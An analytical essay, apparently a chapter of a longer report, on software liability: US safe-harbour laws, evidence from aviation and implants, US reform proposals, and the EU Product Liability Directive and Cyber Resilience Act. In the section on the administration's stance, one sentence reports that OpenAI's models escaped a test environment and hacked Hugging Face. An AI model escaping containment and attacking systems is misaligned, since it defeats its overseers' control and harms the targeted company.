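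Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 created the first state safe harbour for data security, a legal rule that rewards firms for following specified practices by protecting them from liability. Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses* explains that a firm sued over a breach can defend itself by showing that its security programme conformed to a recognised standard. Burgess (2018), in *Ohio’s Data Protection Act*, points out that the law neither sets a minimum standard nor makes firms liable for falling short of one. Several other states have copied it.

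No published study appears to have measured whether these laws changed what firms do or how often they suffer breaches. The effect would be hard to measure, because a firm claims the defence only after someone sues it, and nobody has a list of the firms that prepared to claim it. The laws could either raise or lower spending on security. If the booking firm had to pay a $2.5 million settlement after each breach, it would spend $100,000 a year on security. It would spend up to about $212,000 a year to meet a standard that protected it from those settlements. But if the standard cost only $60,000 a year, the firm would cut its spending to that amount, and its yearly chance of a breach would rise from 3.3% to 4.5%.

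### Rewards for programmers

Liability falls on a firm, but its programmers write the bugs, so the firm has to pass the incentive on to them. *Security Incentivization* (Rass, Pinzger and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward for secure code on 84 students at an Austrian university. The students earned course points worth up to a full grade, not money, although the title refers to "micropayments".

The 14 student teams each built a multiplayer game with an Android app and a server. For eight teams, the bonus depended on reducing warnings per line of code from automatic security scanners. For the other six, it depended on a scanner for general code quality. Both groups saw both sets of results. The median team with the security bonus had 0.05 warnings per line and the median team without it had 0.08, a statistically significant difference.

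The experiment is weaker evidence than that result suggests. The difference was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for the gap between app code and server code. Teams with the security bonus also had about 70% fewer warnings in their server code by the end of the first of the three project stages, when students could not yet earn a bonus, and that lead did not grow significantly once the bonus began. These teams may have been better from the start, or they may have worked more carefully because they knew a bonus was coming. However, the bonus rewarded improvement, which if anything gave them a reason to start badly.

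Scanner warnings are also an imperfect measure of security. Many are false alarms, scanners miss real flaws, and one of the three scanners in the experiment mainly checks code quality. If a firm tied programmers' pay to warnings, it might get code that triggers fewer warnings but is no more secure. The experiment shows that a firm can cheaply automate such a reward, but not that the reward would reduce breaches.

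### Light aircraft

In private aviation, some people became safer after they lost the right to sue. By the 1980s, American makers of small private planes faced lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier. Cessna and Beech stopped making such planes, and Piper went bankrupt. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which barred product-liability claims over planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old. According to a congressional audit, lawsuits against a typical maker fell from a high of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

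Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, compared planes over 18 years old with younger planes before and after the Act. The older planes, which lost liability cover, became about 11% less likely to have an accident in a given year. The drop was almost the same when Helland and Tabarrok looked only at planes that turned 18 after 1994. It disappeared when they reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987, as it should if the Act caused the drop. The published version puts the drop at 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

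The explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. Owners who could no longer sue retired more old planes, wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often, and flew far less at night. Accidents fell partly because owners flew less, so the fall overstates the improvement in safety per flight. Owners also lost the benefit of the flights they gave up.

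Nelson and Drews (2008) argue in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that liability made the fleet more dangerous. They report that makers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and they attribute a 90% fall in sales of new planes to this rise. Owners kept flying old planes instead, which raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Other factors may have depressed sales in those years, but Cessna and Piper returned to the market soon after the Act.

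This evidence does not show that liability fails to make manufacturers careful. A plane's design is already set when it turns 18, so the comparison holds the manufacturer's care fixed and measures only the owner's. Helland and Tabarrok chose this case for that reason.

Hotels that install the booking firm's patches are like the pilots, because compensation could make them less careful. Guests and patients don't install patches, so compensating them would involve much less moral hazard. Software makers can also keep repairing their products, unlike the makers of old planes. An 18-year limit on liability did little harm to aircraft safety because the makers had little left to do, but a similar limit for software would weaken the maker's reason to keep supplying patches. The price effect could apply more directly to software, because if liability makes new software expensive, customers may keep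 using old versions that are easier to attack.

### Medical implants

The strongest evidence that liability can stop useful products comes from firms that supplied raw materials. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Implants were a tiny part of these suppliers' business, and many stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

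Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, counted American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995 and compared those for implants, excluding jaw and breast implants, with those for devices that do not go into the body. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign implant firms, which could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers. Patenting of polymers, the suppliers' own field, did not fall.

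In 1998 Congress exempted material suppliers from liability as long as they did not help to design or make the implants. Implant patenting recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients and firms at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not subtract any benefit from keeping unsafe implants off the market.

This is an extreme case. Earlier studies had found that firms with higher liability costs spent more on research on average, partly because liability rewards safer designs. Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, later studied lawsuits against leading device firms and found a milder effect: firms introduced fewer new products in the categories where lawsuits occurred, but not in others, and patenting did not slow.

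Software makers also depend on suppliers that earn little from each use of their work, such as the foundation behind Apache Struts, the program through which attackers broke into Equifax. A foundation or volunteer facing a bill like Equifax's would have more reason to withdraw than DuPont had. Galasso and Luo think suppliers are most likely to pull out where harm is hard to predict and the firms they supply are small enough to go bankrupt. Both conditions are common in software.

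### Whether the gains justify the cost

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, doubt that product liability is worth its legal expenses even for physical goods, because the gains in safety are often small. Firms already lose sales when their products hurt people, and regulators set safety rules for many products. Where both pressures are strong, as with many widely sold products, liability may add little safety.

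The law professors Zipursky and Goldberg replied that this evidence comes "nowhere near" proving the point. They added that Polinsky and Shavell ignored other benefits of letting injured people sue, and concluded that the case for some form of product liability is "really quite easy".

The objection about evidence has merit. A study may find no effect on accidents because liability does nothing, or because accidents are too rare and have too many causes for the study to detect one. The aircraft research is better evidence about pilots than about manufacturers.

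Much of the disagreement does not apply to software, because Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability may be desirable where markets and regulation are weak. Both put little pressure on software makers, since buyers cannot judge security and regulators have mostly pursued the organisations that lost data. Polinsky and Shavell's point about legal expenses still applies in full.

How a loss is transferred therefore matters as much as who ends up bearing it. Card networks reassign fraud losses through routine charges between banks and shops, and American banks refunded disputed withdrawals without a trial. Both methods should use up far less of the money than lawsuits do. They work because a fraudulent payment is a known sum on a known account, unlike the loss from a leaked medical record.

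In these cases, people consistently took more care when they bore a loss and had an obvious precaution to take. Shops bought terminals, and pilots stayed on the ground at night. But no case is a good measure of whether makers take more care when they face larger claims, which is the aim of software liability. The British and American banks come closest, but their data are the weakest. Software, unlike aviation, also has adversaries who look for the remaining gaps, as criminals with copied cards did. If liability made the booking firm more secure, some of its attackers would turn to a rival's product, and total harm would fall by less than the drop in the firm's own breach rate suggests.

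The harm to innovation depended heavily on which firms in the supply chain faced the claims. DuPont could abandon implants at almost no cost, but a firm that sells only booking software cannot do the same with its product. A rule that held the seller of the finished program liable, and spared people who write free components, would divide liability as Congress did for implants in 1998. The seller would then have to check the components it used or pay someone else to.

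## Proposals to make software makers liable, and the objections

American officials have twice proposed making the firm that sells a finished program liable for insecure code, and Congress has passed neither proposal. The first came from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group of lawmakers and outside experts that Congress created in 2019 to plan the country's defence against cyberattacks. In March 2020 it recommended that "final goods assemblers" pay for damage from attacks on vulnerabilities they knew about and had not patched. Nextgov's *The Liability Plan to Hold Software Producers Accountable for Cybersecurity* (2020) explains that a final goods assembler is the single legal entity that enters into the licence agreement with the user of a finished product. The rule would have covered applications, operating systems, industrial control systems, laptops and phones.

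The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (July 2020), a set of 54 staff drafts, turned the idea into bill text. According to Musser, a maker would meet its duty by releasing a patch within 90 days of learning about a vulnerability. If it took longer, victims could recover up to 15% of the maker's annual revenue for injuries, damaged property and economic losses of more than $75,000.

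The bill would have spared most of the makers discussed so far. A breach at the booking firm costs its 1,000 customers $16,000 each, so none reaches $75,000. Progress released a patch for MOVEit within days of learning about the thefts, so it would have owed nothing. The bill would mainly punish makers that knew of a flaw and ignored it. It might also discourage makers from looking for flaws, because the 90 days begin only when they find one. Lawfare's *Software Liability Is Just a Starting Point*, a reply to the commission, argues that liability also needs clear security standards, should apply to the whole supply chain and should give organisations a reason to install patches quickly.

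The Biden administration went further in its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023. Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* describes a planned law that would stop makers from using contracts to pass liability to users, set a higher standard of care for software in high-risk uses, and offer a safe harbour to firms that develop software securely. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *White House Strategy Prompts Debate Over Secure Software* (2023) thought it would give makers a strong financial incentive but could also produce a "cornucopia of litigation". No such law followed, although The Record's *The struggle for software liability* reports that the government has carried out virtually all of the Solarium Commission's other recommendations.

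The Trump administration has dropped the 2023 plan to shift liability. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), published in March, uses the word "liability" once, in a promise to "reduce compliance burdens, address liability, and better align regulators". The strategy gives no details, and the context suggests that this means protecting firms from lawsuits at least as much as exposing them to more. Mayer Brown (2026) lists the 2023 plan among the policies that the new strategy departs from. The administration has also reversed a Biden-era effort to impose stricter security requirements on the government's own software suppliers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026).

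Musser expected that only another high-profile attack affecting the government would show whether the administration could change its mind. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which provides a partial test because the victim was a private company. The next month, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was still arguing against new rules for AI, which he said would be obsolete within 48 hours, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026).

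Britain has relied on a voluntary approach. In May 2025 the government published a Software Security Code of Practice, with 14 principles for firms that sell software to other organisations. That year cyberattacks stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and disrupted the retailers Marks & Spencer and the Co-op. In November the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee called for a law that would make software developers liable for avoidable vulnerabilities. Such a law would not have prevented every one of these attacks, because the intruders at Marks & Spencer got in by impersonating someone rather than through faulty code.

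### Judging the code or the work behind it

A liability law has to specify what a court should examine. Under products liability, the court asks whether a reasonable alternative design of the program would have avoided the harm, while under negligence it looks at how the maker wrote and tested the program. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 123 articles published between 1967 and 2023, of which 97 discussed products liability and 95 discussed negligence. Of the 86 that discussed both, only seven endorsed both, and neither approach came to dominate over time. The articles are not a representative sample, but they fit the impression that lawyers have debated this question for decades without settling it.

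The law professors Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky favour products liability because it would demand more of software makers. They worry that a negligence court would excuse a maker that had met every requirement of an industry framework and still sold an unsafe program. Musser doubts that products liability and negligence differ much in practice. A car maker can argue that a safer design would have cost too much, but correcting a software flaw usually costs almost nothing once someone has found it. The dispute is therefore over how hard the maker should have looked for the flaw, which is a question about its process.

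Jim Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), proposes using both tests. Schneier (2024), in *On Software Liabilities*, summarises the plan as sorting vulnerabilities into three groups:

- Some flaws are so easy to find and fix that the maker should be liable for them automatically. Dempsey would draw this minimum standard from the list of common software weaknesses that the MITRE Corporation keeps under a government contract.
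- Other flaws are so hard to find that no one could reasonably expect the maker to catch them. A safe harbour would protect a maker that had followed a secure development process.
- For the flaws in between, courts would judge the design, as they do with cars and consumer products.

MOVEit had the same flaw as the booking firm's search box, and that flaw is one of the best-known weaknesses on MITRE's list. Dempsey's minimum standard could therefore have made Progress liable for damage that the Solarium bill would have excused.

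Steven Lipner, a veteran of software security whom Musser cites, thinks that lists of flaws a maker must fix have limited use, because the same flaw can be dangerous in one program and harmless in another. Dempsey's plan partly answers this objection, because regulators would choose the flaws by observing which ones attackers routinely exploit (Livesay, 2024, *Stanford's Dempsey calls for mix of legislation and standards*). But a flaw that attackers often exploit in web applications may still pose little risk in a program that never connects to the internet.

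### What counts as reasonable care

Bryan Choi, a law professor, proposes that courts judge software developers by the standards of a profession, as they do doctors. He argues that software is too complex for any checklist or formal measure to separate good work from bad. A court would instead hear experts on what competent developers normally do and decide whether the defendant fell short.

One objection to judging developers by normal practice is that the practice may be poor. Courts can allow for this. In a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care. Another objection is that software developers need no licence, and in 1992 a federal court in New Jersey refused to treat them as professionals. Choi replies that a profession is defined by its reliance on judgment. The hardest problem is that malpractice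 liability normally falls on individuals, while most programmers are employees. Choi thinks they could bear it, perhaps with insurance, but Musser is sceptical because one programmer's mistake can harm millions of customers at once.

The more popular approach relies on written standards. Of the 123 articles in the survey by Hamin and colleagues, 47 discussed using secure-development standards to define what the law requires, and 34 endorsed the idea. The usual American candidate is the Secure Software Development Framework, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers practices such as testing code, evaluating components written by others and investigating vulnerability reports. But organisations are meant to choose the practices that suit their own risks, so a judge could not use the framework alone to decide what the booking firm should have done.

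More specific rules make it easier for firms to know what the law requires, but they leave gaps. Hamin and colleagues point out that Microsoft has suffered severe incidents despite promoting its own secure-development principles. One compromise, proposed by the law professor Charlotte Tschider, is for a regulator to certify firms in advance, so that a firm knows before a lawsuit whether the safe harbour protects it. Other proposals would leave that question to the trial, which would create more uncertainty for the firm but let the court consider what the firm knew about the threat it faced.

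Derek Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, assume that software will never be perfect. They expect a safe harbour to change behaviour because firms value legal certainty. They cite as a precedent the American copyright law that protects online services from liability for their users' infringements if the services follow set rules, such as removing infringing material when notified. Nearly all such services comply. The comparison is imperfect because a service can easily tell whether it has removed a file, but no one can be sure that a program is secure. As with Ohio's safe harbour, a standard that is cheap to meet could lead careful firms to spend less.

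### Who may sue, and for how much

Who should enforce the law depends on its purpose. Victims need a right to sue if the law is meant to compensate them, but a regulator may do better at making software more secure. A regulator can act before an attack, while private plaintiffs must wait until harm occurs. In the survey, articles that aimed to improve security were more likely than the others to favour enforcement by the federal government. Eight articles endorsed both government enforcement and private lawsuits.

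Proposals also have to say what happens when a customer ignores a patch. Forty of the articles mentioned users' conduct, but few examined how liability would change it. Ending the maker's liability once it released a patch would keep customers careful, but it would also let makers flood them with urgent updates.

Musser (2025), in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software*, notes that most American proposals concentrate on the standard of care and give little attention to damages or anything else that follows a finding of liability. The Solarium bill's cap on damages, for example, appears to apply to each lawsuit rather than each incident. Musser calculates that if each of the 425 Fortune 500 companies that used SolarWinds' products in 2020 had sued and won the maximum, SolarWinds would have owed 6,375% of its annual revenue.

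A cap on liability for the whole incident would create the opposite problem, too little security spending. Suppose the booking firm were liable for all the harm from a breach, without a threshold or a grace period, but only up to 15% of revenue. With 1,000 customers paying $3,000 a year, its revenue is $3 million and the most it could owe is $450,000. Its own loss from a breach would rise from $2 million to $2.45 million. The security spending that is best for the firm would rise from $50,000 a year to about $61,000, while the best level for everyone is $250,000.

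Musser also raises an economic objection to any cap. If a seller cannot charge enough to cover the harm its product causes, the product may do more harm than good, and a cap helps keep it on the market. Defenders of caps usually argue that cyberattacks can hit every customer at once and are hard to insure against. Evidence from caps on American medical malpractice liability is mixed. Some studies found that caps steadied insurance markets or brought more doctors to rural areas, while a study of Texas found that they reduced patient safety without attracting more doctors.

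### Musser's case against singling out vulnerabilities

Nearly all these proposals cover vulnerabilities but not other bugs. Musser argues against this by comparing NotPetya with the CrowdStrike outage, which had similar effects. Russian intelligence spread NotPetya by hijacking the update system of Linkos Group, the small firm behind M.E.Doc, and Musser thinks the firm almost certainly could not have stopped the attack. CrowdStrike appears to have sent out an update without testing it properly. Yet nearly every current proposal would expose a firm like Linkos to liability and spare CrowdStrike, because no attacker exploited CrowdStrike's bug.

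Musser overstates the contrast. The head of Ukraine's cyber police said in July 2017 that antivirus companies had repeatedly warned Linkos about its security. The Solarium bill would also have spared Linkos unless the company had known about the flaw for 90 days. But CrowdStrike would indeed escape liability under every proposal that requires an attack, however careless it had been.

Musser also argues that courts would struggle to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug. Some bugs become vulnerabilities only in certain configurations, or only after someone discovers how to exploit them. Researchers have also shown that a few pieces of tape can make a self-driving car's software misread a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The tape tricks the software without breaching any security barrier, so it is unclear whether the weakness counts as a vulnerability. Musser admits that the distinction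 works better for stolen data, since an accidental bug seldom puts records into a criminal's hands. This concession matters because most of the lawsuits discussed earlier involve stolen data.

Musser argues that the proposals do not fit existing law because they would make software makers pay for losses that hackers cause but not for the same losses when the makers cause them directly. Musser compares this to making car makers pay pedestrians hit by reckless drivers but not drivers injured when the car malfunctions.

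The argument with the most practical weight is that a maker liable for vulnerabilities but not for bugs has a reason to rush out a patch, even if it damages customers' systems more than an attack probably would. One patch for a flaw in Intel processors slowed some devices by up to 50%, and a court dismissed the owners' negligence claims under the economic loss rule. Under the Solarium bill, the pressure to rush would be greatest as the 90 days ran out. Governments might welcome a rushed patch that shuts out foreign spies, but customers would bear the damage. Congress could remove this problem by also holding makers liable for damage their patches cause.

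Musser would limit who can sue rather than which flaws count. Software makers would owe a duty of reasonable care, covering all bugs, only to customers with whom they have a contract or something close to one. The proposal is modeled on professional malpractice, one of the few areas where American law lets a client sue for purely financial loss caused by negligence. Clients need this protection because they cannot judge a professional's work, and courts are suspicious of contracts that try to remove it. Software buyers likewise cannot judge the code they buy. Under this proposal, Delta could sue CrowdStrike for ordinary negligence, without having to prove gross negligence to get around the contract.

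Such a duty would leave out hotel guests, patients and everyone else without a contract. Musser replies that a breached business usually loses much more than any single consumer, so its lawsuit would still deter careless makers. Musser also argues that because one flaw can harm every user at once, any rule that keeps liability bearable will leave some victims without a remedy.

The first reply holds only if businesses bear much of the harm. If the booking firm's customers bear half of the $16 million and can recover all of their share, the firm's loss from a breach rises from $2 million to $10 million. Its best security spending is then about $174,000, well over halfway from $50,000 to $250,000. If guests and patients bear all of the $16 million, the duty changes nothing unless they can make the hotels and clinics pay. Those businesses could then try to recover the money from the firm, but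 the MOVEit settlements suggest that it would amount to only a few dollars per person. In the NotPetya attack, the eight companies hit directly bore about a fifth of the measured loss, and their customers would have had no claim.

The second reply supports limiting liability better than it supports this particular limit. Musser accepts that even a maker's direct customers could bankrupt it after a failure on the scale of CrowdStrike's. A regulator's fine could reflect the harm to guests and patients without inviting millions of claims, so a narrow right to sue would leave less harm unaddressed if a regulator could also impose fines.

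### Perfect security, small makers and checklists

Opponents often say it is unfair to hold makers liable because no one can write perfectly secure software. Schneier answers that no restaurant can rule out food poisoning, yet restaurants are liable when they serve unsafe food. Courts also divide responsibility for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and others, and could do the same for hackers, software makers and network owners. The economic case for liability does not require perfect security either, since even the best level of security spending leaves some risk of a breach.

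The cost to small makers is a more serious concern. A law could exempt firms below a certain revenue or number of sales, or hold them to a lower standard. But a small firm can make an important product. An exemption based on revenue might have covered Linkos, whose program ran on the networks of multinational companies. Basing the standard on how much harm a program could do would avoid this problem, but a small firm with a widely used program might be unable to afford to meet it.

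The current administration's main objection is that security rules become what its strategy calls a "costly checklist". Wong, quoted in R Street's *Stakeholders identify challenges facing Cairncross as top White House cyber official*, said that the Biden framework risked a "rigid, one-size-fits-all model". The objection applies most directly to safe harbours that reward a firm for completing listed steps. It applies less to Dempsey's minimum standard, which tests whether the finished program contains a known flaw, and hardly at all to Choi's professional standard, which has no list. The weakness of Choi's standard is that firms would not know exactly what the law expected until courts had decided enough cases.

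Liability could also help large makers dominate the market, because they can spread the cost of securing a program over more customers. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* warns more broadly that tort liability could bring software's dynamism "to a dramatic halt".

Europe's data-protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence about concentration. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European users in the week after GDPR enforcement began. They tended to drop smaller suppliers, which raised concentration in the supplier market by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted among advertising suppliers. Liability might have a longer-lasting effect, because the large maker's cost advantage is permanent. Customers of a large maker also get the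 same protection for less. But concentration makes each remaining flaw more dangerous, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

### Volunteers who write open-source code

Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change for free, under a licence in which its developers accept no responsibility for harm. Companies build it into products they sell. In 2021 researchers found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free component that records what a program does. Musser reports that as many as 93% of cloud servers used it and that one American federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw.

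Hardly anyone wants to make developers of open-source code liable for its defects. None of the nine articles in the survey that raised the question endorsed liability for them, and the 2023 strategy explicitly exempted them. Hobbyists, academics and researchers write much of this code, and they could withdraw as easily as the suppliers of implant materials did. The threat of a lawsuit could also deter people from contributing security fixes, and a court would have to decide which of perhaps hundreds of contributors to blame. Choi, however, has proposed liability for some open-source developers. Others would hold them liable only if they spread malicious code on purpose.

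Musser's plan needs no exemption for open-source volunteers, because they have no contract with the people who use their code. The other proposals have to write an exemption into the law, and deciding who qualifies may be difficult, since large companies also publish open-source code and pay employees to maintain it.

Exempting open-source volunteers from liability does not settle who will pay to secure their work. In *Tragedy of the Digital Commons* (2023), Sharma argues that the companies that profit from open-source code should pay. One way to make them do so is to hold the seller of a finished product liable for its components. Hamin and colleagues expect that requiring sellers to use open-source code responsibly would lead them to contribute more fixes to the projects they depend on.

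But a fix that the booking firm paid for would also protect every rival that used the same component, so the firm would do best to wait for someone else to pay. Liability for the finished product reduces this incentive to wait but doesn't remove it. A compulsory charge on all companies that sell products containing open-source code could pay for work that none of them would fund alone, but someone would have to decide how much each company owes and which components to repair first.

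## The European Union's liability and security rules for software

Congress has passed none of these proposals, but the European Union has made software makers liable for defects, though only for some kinds of loss. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 directive on defective goods and imposes strict liability. Because a directive binds governments rather than companies, each of the 27 member states has until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

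### When a program is defective

Under the old directive, lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new one, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), lists it as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that courts use to interpret the articles, extend this to programs that customers reach over the internet, so the booking firm's software counts even though it runs on the firm's own servers. E-books, media files and bare source code do not count.

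A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. A vulnerability can make a program defective, for instance when the program breaches a cybersecurity rule that bears on safety, but not every vulnerability does. A European court will therefore have to decide how much security people can reasonably expect, whereas a court in Shavell's model of strict liability has to decide only how much harm was done. This is close to the American question of due care, except that the court examines the program rather than the maker's conduct, so a maker that took every sensible precaution can still be held liable.

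A program can also become defective after the sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. A software maker loses that defence if the defect is due to a missing security update and the product is still under its control. A product stays under the maker's control as long as the maker is able to supply updates, even if it has not promised any, so announcing the end of support may not end its liability. A maker that issues no updates may have to pay for the resulting harm, even though the directive does not oblige it to issue them.

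Issuing a patch does not in itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Otherwise makers would have had a reason to delay patches.

### Proving the claim

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Claimants can rarely do this alone, because the maker has the code, the logs and the test results. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, as far as necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can make the maker present the evidence in a form that a layperson can follow.

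The court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The maker fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

If the product is defective and the harm is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. In technically complex cases, a claimant who still faces excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link after disclosure needs to show only that it is likely. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

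These rules shift less of the burden of proof to the defendant than the American rule that made banks refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud. The size of the difference will depend on national courts. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Sweden regards the directive's presumptions as reversing the burden of proof in practice, although the recitals describe them as a way to avoid doing so.

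### Defences, contracts and hackers

A maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. The maker's own ignorance is irrelevant. Progress did not know about the flaw in MOVEit, but this defence would probably have failed because the flaw was of a well-known type. Member states may drop the defence in some circumstances, and Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that Finland's draft law leaves it out.

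The directive has no safe harbour. Complying with a legal requirement is a defence only if that requirement caused the defect, and following an industry framework is not a defence.

Makers cannot contract out of liability either. A licence that supplied a program "as is", or capped damages at a year's fees, would not bind an injured person. National law may not cap the maker's liability, which rules out a limit like the Solarium bill's 15% of revenue. The one concession to small firms is that a company that builds a small firm's software component into its product can agree not to seek reimbursement from that firm, but the injured person can still sue both.

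Under the directive, a hacker's act does not reduce the liability of a maker whose product was defective, whereas American courts hesitate to hold one party responsible for another's crime. The victim's carelessness can reduce or end the maker's liability, for example if the victim neglected to install an update. This resembles the contributory negligence defence in Shavell's model.

### Who can claim, and for what

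Only natural persons, meaning human beings and not companies, can suffer damage that the directive covers, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. It covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

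The victim can recover the financial losses that result from any of these, such as medical bills and lost wages. National law determines whether the victim can also recover compensation for pain and suffering. The old €500 minimum for property claims no longer applies.

Suppose an attacker uses a factory password shared by every unit to get into an internet-connected heating controller and override its temperature limit. Hot water scalds the tenant, a pipe joint fails, and the flat floods.

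| Loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The tenant's medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
| The tenant's pain and suffering | If national law compensates it |
| The tenant's laptop, used for private and freelance work | Yes |
| Family photos on the laptop, with no backup | Yes |
| Clients' files on the laptop | No, because the tenant used them for work |
| The heating system | No, because it is the defective product |
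| Rent lost by the company that owns the flat | No, because a company cannot claim |

The tenant would start with evidence such as a plumber's report that someone had changed the settings remotely, and ask the court to order the maker to disclose its logs and records of reported vulnerabilities. If the maker withheld them, the court would presume a defect. Scalding is a typical result of a failed temperature limit, so the court would probably also presume that the defect caused the injury.

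If the landlord had ignored an update, the maker's liability would depend on when the defect arose. A shared password was there from the start, so the maker would still owe the full amount, because the landlord's failure to update counts as a third party's omission. But if the weakness emerged only years later and the maker promptly offered a patch, the recitals suggest that the maker would not be liable, because installing the patch was outside its control.

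The plumber who fitted the system would normally not be liable under these rules. Germany's Bundesrat, the upper house of its parliament, wanted the German law to state this explicitly, because injured consumers would otherwise tend to sue the tradesman who did the work.

If attackers copy the booking firm's customer records and criminals use the card numbers, the directive does not cover the harm. The recitals distinguish a leak from the destruction or corruption of data, and they list purely financial loss and invasion of privacy among the harms that do not trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) similarly states that companies selling AI agents will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. However, a patient who develops diagnosed depression after criminals publish her medical notes has suffered a personal injury, and could try to show that a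 defect in the software caused it.

The directive, like the American economic loss rule, does not allow recovery for purely financial loss. The companies that NotPetya hit could not have recovered their losses under it, and neither could Delta after the CrowdStrike outage.

People whose data leaks can claim compensation under the GDPR, which the directive does not change. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that fear of misuse can count as damage. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for a Facebook user who had only lost control of personal data. But people bring these claims against organisations that hold or process the data, such as the booking firm, and not usually against a software maker whose customers run the program themselves.

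### What this changes for the booking firm

Most of the $16 million of external harm from a breach at the booking firm is financial. Suppose that 5% of it, or $800,000, is lost private data and injury, perhaps from urgent appointments that clinics missed, and that every victim claims and wins. The firm's own loss from a breach then rises from $2 million to $2.8 million. The amount it is best off spending on security rises from $50,000 a year to about $68,000, which cuts its yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 4.2%. The best amount for society is still $250,000 a year.

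The effect should be much larger for makers of heating controllers, medical devices and car software, whose failures can injure people or damage homes. Americans who are physically injured can already sue for negligence, but European law adds strict liability and makes claims easier to prove.

Even these makers will feel the change slowly, because the directive applies only to products that go on the market after 8 December 2026 (a correction published in May 2026 moved the date by one day). Programs already on sale stay under the old rules unless the maker substantially modifies them, and routine updates do not count. Liability expires ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The directive does not make clear whether each copy of a program starts its own ten-year period, which matters for software that stays on sale for decades.

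### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), sets security duties that apply whether or not anyone is harmed. As a regulation, it applies directly in every member state. It covers "products with digital elements", from baby monitors to computer programs.

Makers will have to design products with security in mind, supply them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and mark them with the CE label showing that they meet EU rules. According to Hannes Snellman's *About the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) (Proposal)*, they must offer security updates for at least five years, though the period can be shorter for products with a shorter expected life. Makers of most products will assess their own compliance, while firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessor. Self-assessment avoids the problem Anderson found with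 laboratories that sellers chose and paid, but it also removes the outside check.

Reporting duties came first and have applied since 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due within a month.

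Like the Solarium bill, the Act sets deadlines that run from when the maker learns of a problem. This could tempt makers not to look for problems, but the Act reduces that temptation by also requiring regular security testing from 11 December 2027, when its main duties begin. That date appears to stand. The EU's legal database marks the Act as changed, but the current consolidated text still bears the Act's publication date of 20 November 2024, as it would after a mere correction, and the reporting duties started on the day originally planned.

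A company that breaks the main security duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a firm with annual revenue of €3 million, the maximum fine is five times its revenue. But GDPR fines for weak security have stayed far below their legal limits, and no regulator has yet had the chance to use these powers.

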